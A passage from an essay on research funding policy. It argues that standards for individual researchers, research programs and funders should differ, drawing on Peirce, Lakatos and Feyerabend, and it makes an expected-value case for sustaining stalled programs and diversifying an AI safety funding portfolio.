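It is unreasonable to hold everyone to the same standard. A single researcher who takes up an idea is, in Peirce's terms, only putting a case on the docket. They should be able to imagine at least one way the work might help, know the best existing method, and report what fails. A supervisor might add a time limit. But if every researcher had to put a number on each step between their work and less harm, most of the numbers would be guesses, and the requirement might well push people toward the duller projects that Ngo worries about.

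Funders can ask more of a program, because it occupies many people for years. Its leaders should be able to say which limits of present methods they hope to remove, publish some predictions before testing them, and compare any method they recommend with a strong baseline. They should also say what would make them shrink the program or change its aim. Lakatos asked people to admit when their predictions fail or when they have no new ones. Doing so takes almost no effort and would help outsiders a great deal. Funders can reasonably make these requests stricter with time. After two years, a program may have little more than a promising idea, but after ten, its leaders should have either a result that others use or a good explanation of why there isn't one.

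Comparing programs is the funder's job, since researchers in one program can't be expected to judge all the others fairly. A funder can also accept a program that will probably fail, if the portfolio contains enough different ways to succeed. Funders can partly avoid Feyerabend's dilemma because they can reduce a program's funding without ending it. Penn and Bauer likewise describe support as changing over time instead of following from one fixed verdict on a project's worth.

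Suppose a stalled program has a 5% chance of recovering and would then be worth 100 units, so its expected value is 5 units. If 2 units would keep a few experienced people working on it, and nobody could rebuild the group in time after it closed, the funder should pay. Spending 20 units on the same chance would be a mistake. General relativity would have been a good candidate for the smaller sum during the thirty years when it stalled.

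A portfolio also needs variety. Resolution works on SLT, agent foundations and oversight together, which is sensible if each needs the others. But all three share an organization and its leaders and depend on many of the same AI companies to use their results, so a funder should not count them as three independent chances of success. Project Hindsight recommended several independent sources of funding for each field, and Resolution has one so far.
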